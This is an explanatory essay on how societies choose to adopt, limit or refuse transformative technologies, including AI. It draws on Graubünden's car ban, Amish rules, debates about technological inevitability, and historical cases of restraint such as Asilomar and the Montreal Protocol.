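# Deliberate Collective Choice about Transformative Technologies, and Who Decides on Deployment

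## What makes a decision about a technology collective and deliberate

A transformative technology is one whose wide use would change the economy, politics or security of whole societies, including the lives of people who do not use it. The car is a familiar example, and many researchers and governments expect advanced artificial intelligence to be another. Hardly any country came to rely on cars through a decision that can be dated, as a parliament's decision to change a tax can be. Researchers who study collective choice about technology start from this difference. They ask whether a society can decide as a body to adopt, limit or refuse such a technology, who would decide, and how a decision differs from something that merely came about. Political theorists, economists and historians have worked on these questions mostly without a shared vocabulary, so a few terms need defining first.

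### The stages of choice

People can make choices about a technology at five stages. Researchers and their funders choose what to investigate. Engineers and firms choose what to build. Someone then decides on a limited release, such as to a few customers, on a few roads, or for a trial period. The fourth stage is deployment at scale, which means putting the technology into use so widely that it affects people who did not choose it. The fifth is adoption, when users decide whether to buy it. The last two overlap in practice, since a million purchases can amount to deployment. The stages are still worth distinguishing, because different people decide at each one and because refusal is usually harder the later it comes. Refusing a technology at one stage also does not mean refusing it at every stage, so a town can keep cars off its streets without refusing research into engines.

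### One canton and the motor car

The car's arrival in Graubünden, an Alpine canton in eastern Switzerland, shows how many different things the word "decision" can cover. In 1897 Gaudenz Issler, a member of the cantonal parliament, bought the canton's first car on condition that he could return it. He soon did, because the roads did not suit it (Landwehr 2024, *Graubünden*). This was an individual choice, since it settled only what Issler himself would drive.

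Where nobody intervened, the car spread through many choices like Issler's, most of which went the other way. The result is an aggregate outcome, meaning one that many separate choices produce without any procedure putting it to the group. The economist Alfred Kahn explained how this differs from a collective choice in a 1966 article quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). If a hundred consumers each choose x, the market delivers X, a hundred times as large, but it does not follow that the same hundred people would have voted for X. A car buyer compares having a car with not having one, on the roads as they stand. Nobody asks that buyer about a city laid out for driving, where a person on foot looks suspicious. Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, mentions a man whom the San Diego police repeatedly arrested for taking long walks at night, until the US Supreme Court ruled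 in his favour. Kahn granted that businesses make larger choices than their customers, since a firm adds up in advance what many buyers will do. But predicting those purchases does not give the buyers a vote on the combined result.

In August 1900 the government of Graubünden banned cars from every road in the canton. (Landwehr gives the date as 24 August; the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), which quotes the decree, gives 17 August.) The government acted on its own authority after complaints about speed, noise and smell, so a few people made a decision that bound everyone. Six years later the cantonal parliament drafted a law to open some of the roads. Opponents took it to a referendum, and on 13 October 1907 the voters emphatically confirmed the total ban.

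A collective decision is a choice that a group makes through a procedure whose result counts as the group's own and binds all its members, including the losing side. The 1907 vote hardly changed the rule on the road, but it made the government's ban of 1900 the canton's own decision. A decision can be collective even if some members have no part in it. Only men voted in 1907, and according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses*, women in Graubünden had no vote on cantonal matters until 1972.

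### What makes a decision deliberate

A collective decision is not always deliberate, since even a whole electorate can vote in a panic or years too late, and one person acting alone can make a deliberate decision. A decision is deliberate when whoever makes it acts before the outcome is fixed, is able to refuse the technology, bases the choice on stated reasons, and has the power to carry it out. Because early evidence about a new technology is thin, a deliberate decision also needs some way to review it later.

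Graubünden acted four years after the first car went on show in Switzerland. The canton now has around 126,000 registered cars for 200,000 inhabitants, and many people in its remote valleys cannot do without one. A ballot today could offer the same "no", but voters would be choosing whether to dismantle their own way of getting to work. Alfred Nordmann, writing about Winner, observes that people argue over emerging technologies while they take the world of cars and power plants as given. (Deciding early has a price too, ignorance of the effects, and writers on technology call the resulting bind the Collingridge dilemma.)

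If people have no real option to refuse a technology, they can only be consulted about how it is introduced. Winner makes this complaint about technology assessment, the practice of studying a new technology's social effects. The researchers usually assume that the change is coming and then record what it does to people, which he compares to measuring the treadmarks after a bulldozer has driven over you. For example, teachers who are told that computers will revolutionise the classroom have no role except to adapt.

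When a government states its reasons for a decision, people can check later whether those reasons still hold. The government justified its decree by citing cases in which cars had endangered mail coaches and other traffic, and warned that further incidents could be catastrophic. Better roads could reduce that danger. The voters' motives were more mixed. Farmers saw no reason to pay for the upkeep of roads used by rich tourists whose cars covered them in dust, hauliers feared for their livelihoods, and the canton had invested in a railway that would face competition from cars.

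A decision requires authority over the thing being decided. A body without that authority can still pass a resolution, which may be worth doing but does not settle the matter. The ban held because the canton controlled its roads, and in 1920 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a constitutional challenge to the ban. But the canton's power stopped at its border. The Swiss National Museum's *The automobile in Switzerland* (2020) describes a jumble of cantonal rules, from Sunday bans to speed limits of 30 km/h. No canton had any say over whether Europe would build cars.

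Graubünden reviewed its ban on cars repeatedly. Landwehr counts nine cantonal votes and one federal one; Swissinfo counts ten ballots, with nine refusals. Circumstances changed between votes. The First World War took the horses, lorries brought in food, and from 1919 a Post Bus cut two hours and fifty minutes from the journey between Reichenau and Flims. On 21 June 1925, 52% of voters lifted the ban, and within six years the number of vehicles had grown tenfold. If the canton had settled the matter permanently in 1907, it would have kept the ban after much of its justification had gone. But the process favoured the car's supporters. They needed to win only one ballot, while opponents had to win every one, because a canton does not easily vote to ban cars again once they are widespread.

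### Winner on sleepwalking

Swissinfo describes Graubünden as unique in Europe. What happened nearly everywhere else fits what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "technological somnambulism". In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983), he wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of human existence". He argued that they judge a new device narrowly, by whether it meets a need, works better than the last one, makes a profit or saves trouble. They notice the larger changes only later and treat them as side effects. He compared this to signing a contract and only then learning its terms.

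Winner blames this sleepwalking on faith in progress and on a common picture of tools, in which engineers deal with how things work and everyone else just uses them and puts them away. That picture leaves nothing to deliberate about. His counterexample is television, which became a babysitter in American homes although few of the people who developed or bought it had intended that. No viewer can change television's place in the culture by turning off a set. Winner also rejects technological determinism, the view that innovation drives social change and leaves people no real choice. His charge of sleepwalking depends on that rejection, because people can't be blamed for missing a choice they never had.

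Winner's description is persuasive, though he argues from well-chosen examples and does not count the cases in which people did stop and look. The sleepwalking metaphor also implies that the problem is entirely one of inattention. Awareness helps only when people have a procedure for acting on it. Kahn's hundred consumers could each see where their separate choices were leading and still have no opportunity to choose the combined result.

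### The Amish congregation

The Amish, a Christian people of the United States and Canada who still travel by horse and buggy, have such a procedure. Kevin Kelly, who visited several communities for The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, found enthusiastic tinkerers, though outsiders tend to think the Amish reject machines as such. In 2015 there were more than 300,000 Amish in nearly 2,200 church districts, according to Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. A district has about sixteen to twenty households, a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. No national body governs the districts, so each sets its own rules while paying attention to what its neighbours do.

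Those rules make up the *Ordnung* (German for "order"), which is usually unwritten. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, members promise at baptism to obey it and affirm it twice a year before communion. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* adds that the congregation must be united on the rules before it can hold communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for them, but he controls what they vote on, and can delay a novelty or ignore it as it gradually spreads.

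The Amish often try a new device before deciding on it. Newport's *Approach Technology Like the Amish* retells Kelly's account, in which a keen early adopter asks the bishops for permission to try something and usually gets it. Nolt describes a looser practice, in which people test the limits of a rule for months or years until the church either accepts the change or tells them to stop. An Amish speaker in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* likewise described change as informal and from the bottom up. The church considers much the same things each time. A minister quoted by Peaceful Societies said that council meetings try to find out how an invention will affect the Amish as a people and a church. Elizabethtown College reports that the Amish think easy mobility by car would pull the community apart. Members may hire a driver but may not own a car.

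Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, already had telephones at home, on party lines shared by several households, when a dispute over them came to a head in 1909 and 1910 (Umble 2003, *Sinful Network or Divine Service*). In an Old Order man's account, reproduced in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, two women talked about a third who was listening on the line, and the quarrel ended up in church. The bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some households complied and others refused. About a fifth of the members left in a split in which the telephone was one issue, although the group that left blames a disagreement over shunning, the avoidance of expelled members. Later, families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

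Who decided is less clear than the outcome, and the Old Order Amish keep few written records. Nolt writes that the households disconnected collectively, while the Old Order man credits the bishops and ministers, which sounds closer to a few leaders deciding for everyone else. The choice was still a real one, because the Old Order Mennonites of the same county, who had similar beliefs and the same telephones, chose differently. Their bishop preached against owning telephones, but in 1907, to avoid a split, he let lay members keep theirs and barred only the clergy from having them.

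The Amish meet most of these conditions. They acted while the wires were easy to take down, they could realistically refuse, and they had reasons. The baptismal vow made the ruling binding, and the *Ordnung* comes up for review every six months. They also find compromises between accepting a technology and rejecting it. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a landline handset that connects to the cellular network, which one settlement devised for its construction crews after ministers objected to private texting. Nolt reports that smartphones pose a harder problem. A century after the 1914 telephone case, an Amish businessman in the same region warned young people that the smartphone makes each person's choices private and invisible, so the congregation cannot discuss them.

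He was speaking in Lancaster County in 2014 to listeners who shared his premises, which is one reason to be cautious about copying the Amish. Members join a church that prizes yielding to the group, so they argue about whether a device harms the community and seldom about whether the community should come first. A country has no such agreement to start from. The stakes for outsiders are also low. A district that gives up telephones changes almost nothing for the farm next door, and it can still ask that farm for a lift or an urgent call. The district can also learn from how its neighbours fare with a technology. "The Amish use us as an experiment", says the researcher Jameson Wetmore, quoted in UnHerd. A whole society deciding about a technology new to the world has no neighbours already using it to learn from.

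Church members are also free to leave, whereas nobody can opt out of the effects of a technology that reaches everyone. People who could not accept the ruling of 1910 formed another church, which kept the peace among those who stayed. Leaving has consequences, since the church may shun a member who breaks the vow, and this probably explains some of the unity at communion.

### Frontier, hosted and open-weight models

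Much of the Amish procedure depends on being able to remove a telephone after trying it. Whether an artificial intelligence model can be withdrawn in the same way depends on how its developer supplies it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, able to write prose and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Its abilities lie in its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send in requests over the internet. The developer can start with a few customers, watch what happens and reconsider before deploying the model at scale. It can also block some uses, alter the model or withdraw it, although withdrawal gets harder once firms and hospitals have built their work around it. With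 an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, so later decisions about the model are made by whoever has one.

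## The argument that powerful technologies cannot be refused

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can still decide not to release the model, or not to build the next one. A common reply is that this would achieve nothing, because somebody else would build it anyway. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*, written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They say that choosing between AI agents that replace workers and tools that help them is a false choice. They argue that the agents will come because they are so useful, and that people can only decide whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them.

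The reasoning is much older than AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once the necessary knowledge and equipment exist, several actors will be able to build a useful technology.
2. At least one of them will want to.
3. Actors who abstain will lose wealth, security or influence to those who do not.
4. So an actor who abstains changes who builds the technology, but not whether somebody builds it.

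If the first two premises hold, someone will build the technology. The third explains why reluctant actors join in, and why the technology then spreads. But the conclusion is only about an actor who abstains alone. To show that all the capable actors together could not refuse, or that some of them could not stop the rest, the argument needs the further premise that they cannot reach or enforce an agreement. As with Kahn's hundred consumers, what is true of each actor separately may be false of them as a group. People who say that a technology "cannot be refused" usually take the further premise for granted.

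### Selection by competition

The strongest theory behind the argument comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2015 he observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of dismissal, and he tried to formulate a defensible version, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, states compete for wealth and security. A society that adopts whatever makes it richer or stronger can conquer, coerce or outproduce one that does not, so its rivals have to copy it or decline. Through this process, which resembles natural selection, the surviving societies eventually have much the same technologies in the areas that matter for power, even if nobody wants that result.

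Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A historian who follows one town for ten years will find lobbying, accidents and close votes. Over a continent and two centuries, much of that cancels out, while competition keeps pushing in the same direction. A history of European transport could leave out Graubünden's refusal to allow cars on its roads, even though it lasted a quarter of a century, most of its residents' adult lives.

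Some statistical evidence supports the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which Milner and Solstad interpret as a sign of stiffer competition. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or "go under."

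The same work counts against the idea that this pressure is irresistible. The pressure varies with the balance of power, and established domestic industries resist it, often with the government's help. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Comin and Hobijn that attributes half of the observed variation in how technologies spread to lobbying. The sample includes only technologies that became important, so it can explain how quickly successful technologies spread, but it can't show how often societies turned down something that would have succeeded.

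### The completion conjecture and technological momentum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes. His technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". This condition is important because the prediction would not apply if there were a lasting collapse or a worldwide halt to research. The conjecture also gives no date, and it concerns capabilities, such as flying across an ocean, which more than one kind of machine might provide.

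Bostrom described scientists who tell a policymaker that cutting funds for a risky field is futile because someone will pursue it anyway. Grace reads him as rejecting this argument. His conjecture does not support it, because it concerns where technology ends up if people keep developing it, while the policymaker wants to know what her cut would change in the next ten or twenty years.

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a society can control the use and scope of a technology while it is young, but that the technology becomes harder to steer as it grows into a large system with its own organisations, skills and equipment. This process, which he called technological momentum, explains why a technology can come to look inevitable although it did not start that way. Cities laid out for driving are an example. On his account, people are mostly right to feel that they cannot refuse an old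 system, but wrong to feel the same way about a new one.

### Will several actors be able to build it?

Much historical evidence supports this premise. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to chart those dependencies across all of history. Once the prerequisites are in place, people who have never met often invent the same thing. Barnett and colleagues cite the Spanish and the Aztecs, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years but both had irrigation, street grids and the concept of zero. As a recent example, they infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

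In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago disputes the lesson about the Aztecs. He points out that they put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull anything. This is a fair example of a useful device that people knew about and did not adopt. But wheeled transport eventually arrived in Mexico with a conquest, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

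Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collects such cases of divergence. Cahokia, for example, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without any writing. A determinist can object that premodern societies tell us little, because only the choices that led towards industry mattered in the end. In *No True Scotland* Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was caused by cheap coal, which would make mining and geography most important, or by the exchange of ideas, which would make the printing press most important. So nobody can yet say which earlier choices led towards industry. He also warns that societies that built in stone left more behind, so the past may look more uniform than it was. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

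Maas makes a good case for admitting this evidence, and he says that how to weigh it is a separate problem. Many of the divergent societies developed far from any rival, where Dafoe's theory leaves the most room for variety. They are good evidence that technology does not follow a single path, but weaker evidence about modern states, which watch each other closely and copy what works.

The number of countries able to develop a technology also matters. Milner and Solstad report that the seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84% of the world's research and development spending in 1995, and that most countries get most of their technology from abroad. The group able to build a technology first may therefore be small, even if many others could copy it later. A small group could more plausibly agree to hold back, though only until the knowledge spreads.

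### Will someone want it, and will the others lose?

Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, answers that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Nobody makes most possible machines because they would be useless, but people also neglect valuable ones. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin was neglected rather than refused, and it did arrive, but the delay counts against the idea that someone will promptly meet a need.

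She also lists technologies that people held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, and Maas has assembled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need more analysis. Barnett and colleagues respond to such lists by arguing that people can easily restrain a technology that has close substitutes. Countries that limit nuclear power, for example, can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In their view, the real test is a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can give.

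This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one they began with. Drago complains that nothing could refute it, because whenever people refuse a technology, a determinist can say that it was not decisive after all. The complaint is a good one unless somebody can identify the decisive technologies beforehand. This was fairly easy with nuclear weapons, since one bomb could destroy a city. With AI, much of the disagreement is about how large the advantage would be and who would get it.

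An actor who abstains loses ground only if the technology benefits whoever builds it. Grace takes the extreme case of an AI system that would very probably kill everyone, including its makers. A rival's intention to build such a system is no reason to build it first, because the builder would gain nothing. Her simple models of racing show that when disaster is less likely, the best move depends on the odds and on what the other side does. This reply is weak because people act on the risk they believe in. If ten developers could build the system and nine think it deadly, the one who disagrees is enough to make the second premise true. Grace recognizes this problem and proposes persuasion. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown, but admits that she has little evidence for this.

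### Some day, soon, in this form, everywhere

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it will exist someday, that it will exist soon, that it will take the form its makers now plan, or that everyone will end up living with it. Writers often argue for one of these claims and then draw conclusions from another.

The argument best supports the claim that the technology will exist some day. If a technology offers a large advantage, has no good substitute and could be developed by several rivals, it is hard to see why the world would refuse it forever. But the claim is hard to disprove because it has no deadline, and it gives little guidance to people who must make decisions this year.

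Even if a technology cannot be refused, it may not come soon. Drago lists decisions that sped up AI before it was profitable. Google published the transformer design that later language models rely on, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect much of it. Drago believes these choices brought general AI decades closer, but that figure is a guess, and the GPT-4 example suggests that developers build such systems soon after the hardware allows it. Still, hardware only sets the earliest possible date, and someone has to fund the remaining work. Mechanize concedes, in a passage of its essay that Drago quotes, that delay or regulation may be possible.

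Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any delay short of a permanent one as no delay at all. She points out that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, time for safety research to advance and for governments and public opinion to change. Most people would spend none of that time on AI, but even a very small share of the total would be a lot of work.

Social constructivists have most to offer in explaining the form a technology takes. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology, and their best-known example is the bicycle. Well-to-do young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and frightening. Other people wanted something safe, and women needed a machine they could ride in a skirt. Some riders valued the air tyre for its comfort, while others thought it ugly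 and a nuisance until bicycles with air tyres began to win races. Eventually the groups stopped arguing and one design became standard, after which it looked like the only sensible one. Pinch and Bijker thought that people come to believe in determinism by looking back in this way.

Their history explains why people ended up with one bicycle design rather than another, but it gives no reason to think that they might have ended up with no bicycle at all. Winner also criticized the approach in 1993 for following the groups that shaped a design and ignoring those who had no say in it but had to live with the result.

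Mechanize's central claim is that AI will replace workers, not merely assist them. Competition may well push companies toward replacement if it is cheaper. Drago thinks people will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that investors could back such tools early, as subsidies supported renewable energy until it could compete on cost. He concedes that this gets harder once many people have lost their jobs and have less to spend.

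The argument depends most on its third premise when it is applied to wide deployment, which tends to be slow even when the advantages are obvious. *Engines of power*, which Dafoe later wrote with Jeffrey Ding, reports that armed forces took many decades to electrify despite strong reasons to do so. How far they got depended on the engineers, industry and infrastructure of the civilian economy. Governments can also keep a technology out, or limit its use, through import rules or strict safety standards. Graubünden and the Amish could refuse machines without fearing that a better-equipped neighbour would invade. A large state facing an armed rival has less freedom to refuse, at least with technologies that matter in war.

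### How the belief can make itself true

The second premise is about what people want, which depends partly on what they expect others to do. An engineer who believes somebody will build a system anyway may feel less responsible for helping to build it, and may want a share of the rewards. Investors reason similarly. If enough people join for this reason, the system arrives sooner, and its arrival seems to confirm their belief that somebody would have built it anyway.

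Drago accuses Mechanize of relying on this effect. He says that few people can do the most advanced work in AI, so the company needs recruits, and that telling them the outcome is fixed makes it easier for them to join. He compares this with Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The criticism is only partly fair, because people can consistently think that something is bound to happen and still work to make it happen earlier, which is what Mechanize says it is doing. But they then need to argue that earlier is better. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author accepts the label of technodeterminist, notes that the Mechanize essay argues at length for inevitability but devotes a paragraph and a half to the benefits of automation and gives no evidence for them.

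Other people also have reasons to talk this way. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, venture capitalists want to hear it in sales pitches, the US National Science Foundation rewards it, and critics of technology often do the same. A warning that a technology will certainly ruin everything also implies that readers have no say. A nationally representative British survey that Grace quotes found that respondents felt they had no control over AI's development. Some attributed this to the power of companies or government, and others to versions of determinism. People who feel this way are unlikely to demand a vote. Nobody in this debate has measured how much sooner a technology arrives because people expect it.

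Expectations can also favour restraint, because a government that sees others holding back has less reason to fear falling behind. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make a country more competitive and, as far as she knows, they never explicitly coordinated.

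## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or limited

People have halted, refused or limited a technology that somebody wanted to pursue in at least six cases: gene splicing, a supersonic airliner, biological weapons, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and the genetic modification of human beings. Countries have coordinated a little on the last of these, through scientific summits and separate national bans. It helps to compare who decided in each case, at what stage and by what procedure, what made compliance possible, and how long the restraint held.

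### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that a laboratory has joined together from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, because the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the worry spread from there. (He directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, while the rules took shape.)

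By June 1973 researchers had a much easier way to cut and join DNA. At a conference in New Hampshire, the participants who had stayed for the last morning discussed the dangers for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at MIT for a day in April 1974. Berg recalled Norton Zinder, one of the six, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July the group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or from bacteria.

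The letter also called for an international meeting to judge the risks. About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg made the final invitation list himself. The organisers wrote a statement during the last night, and on the final morning Berg put it to votes by show of hands, aiming to finish by lunch. Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it. Under *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), most of the work could resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous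 germs.

Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the halt. He was its leading author and so not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Scientists had an unusual reason to comply, because they earn credit for a discovery by publishing it first and would have gained little from a forbidden experiment done in secret. The NIH also paid for most of the work and could withhold its money. The day after the Asilomar meeting, an NIH committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies made the few private laboratories in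 the field follow them too. Congress passed none of the twelve bills its members introduced on the subject, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own review board.

The halt lasted about seven months. The strict rules lasted until the end of 1978, when the NIH eased them because no experiment had done any harm. Asilomar delayed some research and put the rest under supervision, but it did not stop the technology. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy more in the idea that scientists can govern themselves than in any particular rule. At the time, a group called Science for the People argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. Berg thought the approach had worked because scientists settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed,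 and because everyone at the meeting wanted the research to go on. He doubted that it could settle disputes in which money or moral conviction divides people.

### The supersonic airliner

The US Congress made the clearest decision of the six, although it decided only to stop funding a supersonic airliner. Since the 1960s the federal government had paid for most of the development of the airliner, which Boeing was to build. Boeing had not yet completed a prototype when the House of Representatives voted in March 1971 to end the funding. The Senate followed on 24 March by 51 votes to 46, against President Nixon's wishes. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports and the sonic boom, a shock wave that people hear as a bang all along the flight path. Some scientists also warned that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer.

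Nobody had to enforce the vote. Boeing was free to continue with its own money but did not, and no private investor replaced the government's funding. The vote did not stop Britain and France from building Concorde, but only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways or Air France, and the last retired in 2003. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which closed off many routes airlines might have wanted.

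According to the inevitability argument, a country that abstains from a technology will fall behind. When the United States alone abstained from building supersonic airliners, it lost very little. No American supersonic airliner has carried passengers, although the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025 and President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban on overland supersonic flight that June.

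### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but allows work on vaccines and other defences. Governments negotiated the text, and each bound itself by joining. The United States and the Soviet Union made this decision late, after both had built such weapons.

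Many governments could accept the ban on biological weapons because they thought poorly of the weapons. Nixon called their consequences unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, expanded its secret programme at about the time the ban took effect, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

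The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological warfare off the agenda because they considered it already covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Yet the Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to the meeting, was then planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. Weapons laboratories do not need to publish, so they were not under the pressure that kept university biologists compliant.

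The Convention remains in force, but its members have never agreed on inspections, and the United States rejected a draft plan for them in 2001. Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say* describes how American defence officials confronted their Chinese counterparts in 2019 about experiments with marine nerve toxins in military laboratories. Such work can serve defence or attack, and suspicions are hard to settle because the Convention gives nobody the right to inspect the laboratories.

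### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Governments restricted CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) when the chemicals were already in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world, the stage at which a technology is usually hardest to refuse. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. At later meetings governments agreed to phase them out. Under the Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for every member, including those that voted against.

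A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and a fund paid poorer members to convert their factories. Manufacturers could also switch to other chemicals, though these still needed development. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when customers had no reason to pay more for them, and took it up again once regulation looked likely.

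The Montreal Protocol has been in force since 1989, and every member of the United Nations has joined. It has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

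### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. It became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad support in society. Only national rules were binding, and they varied. Many European countries had prohibited the practice, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials, and China had guidelines against it but no clear penalty.

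In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Fertility clinics could already protect the children of fathers with the virus more simply, by washing the sperm. Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans but had not made them public, so the violation came to light only after the twins were born. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made the practice a crime. Berg joined other scientists in 2019 in calling for a global moratorium.

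The restraint has mostly held since, but some people are now testing it. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue about the circumstances, if any, in which South Africa should allow it. "Three-person IVF", which uses genetic material from a second woman, suggests how bans in only some countries might fail. The United States prohibits the technique, but the news site STAT found that clinics in countries without rules routinely offer it to patients from abroad.

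### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 of them according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in the journal *Science* against creating one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and crops might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists once had the long-term goal of making such organisms but changed their minds after analysing the danger.

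People are trying to stop mirror life at the research stage, earlier than in any of the other five cases except Asilomar. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. The organism itself would have hardly any use beyond the achievement of making it.

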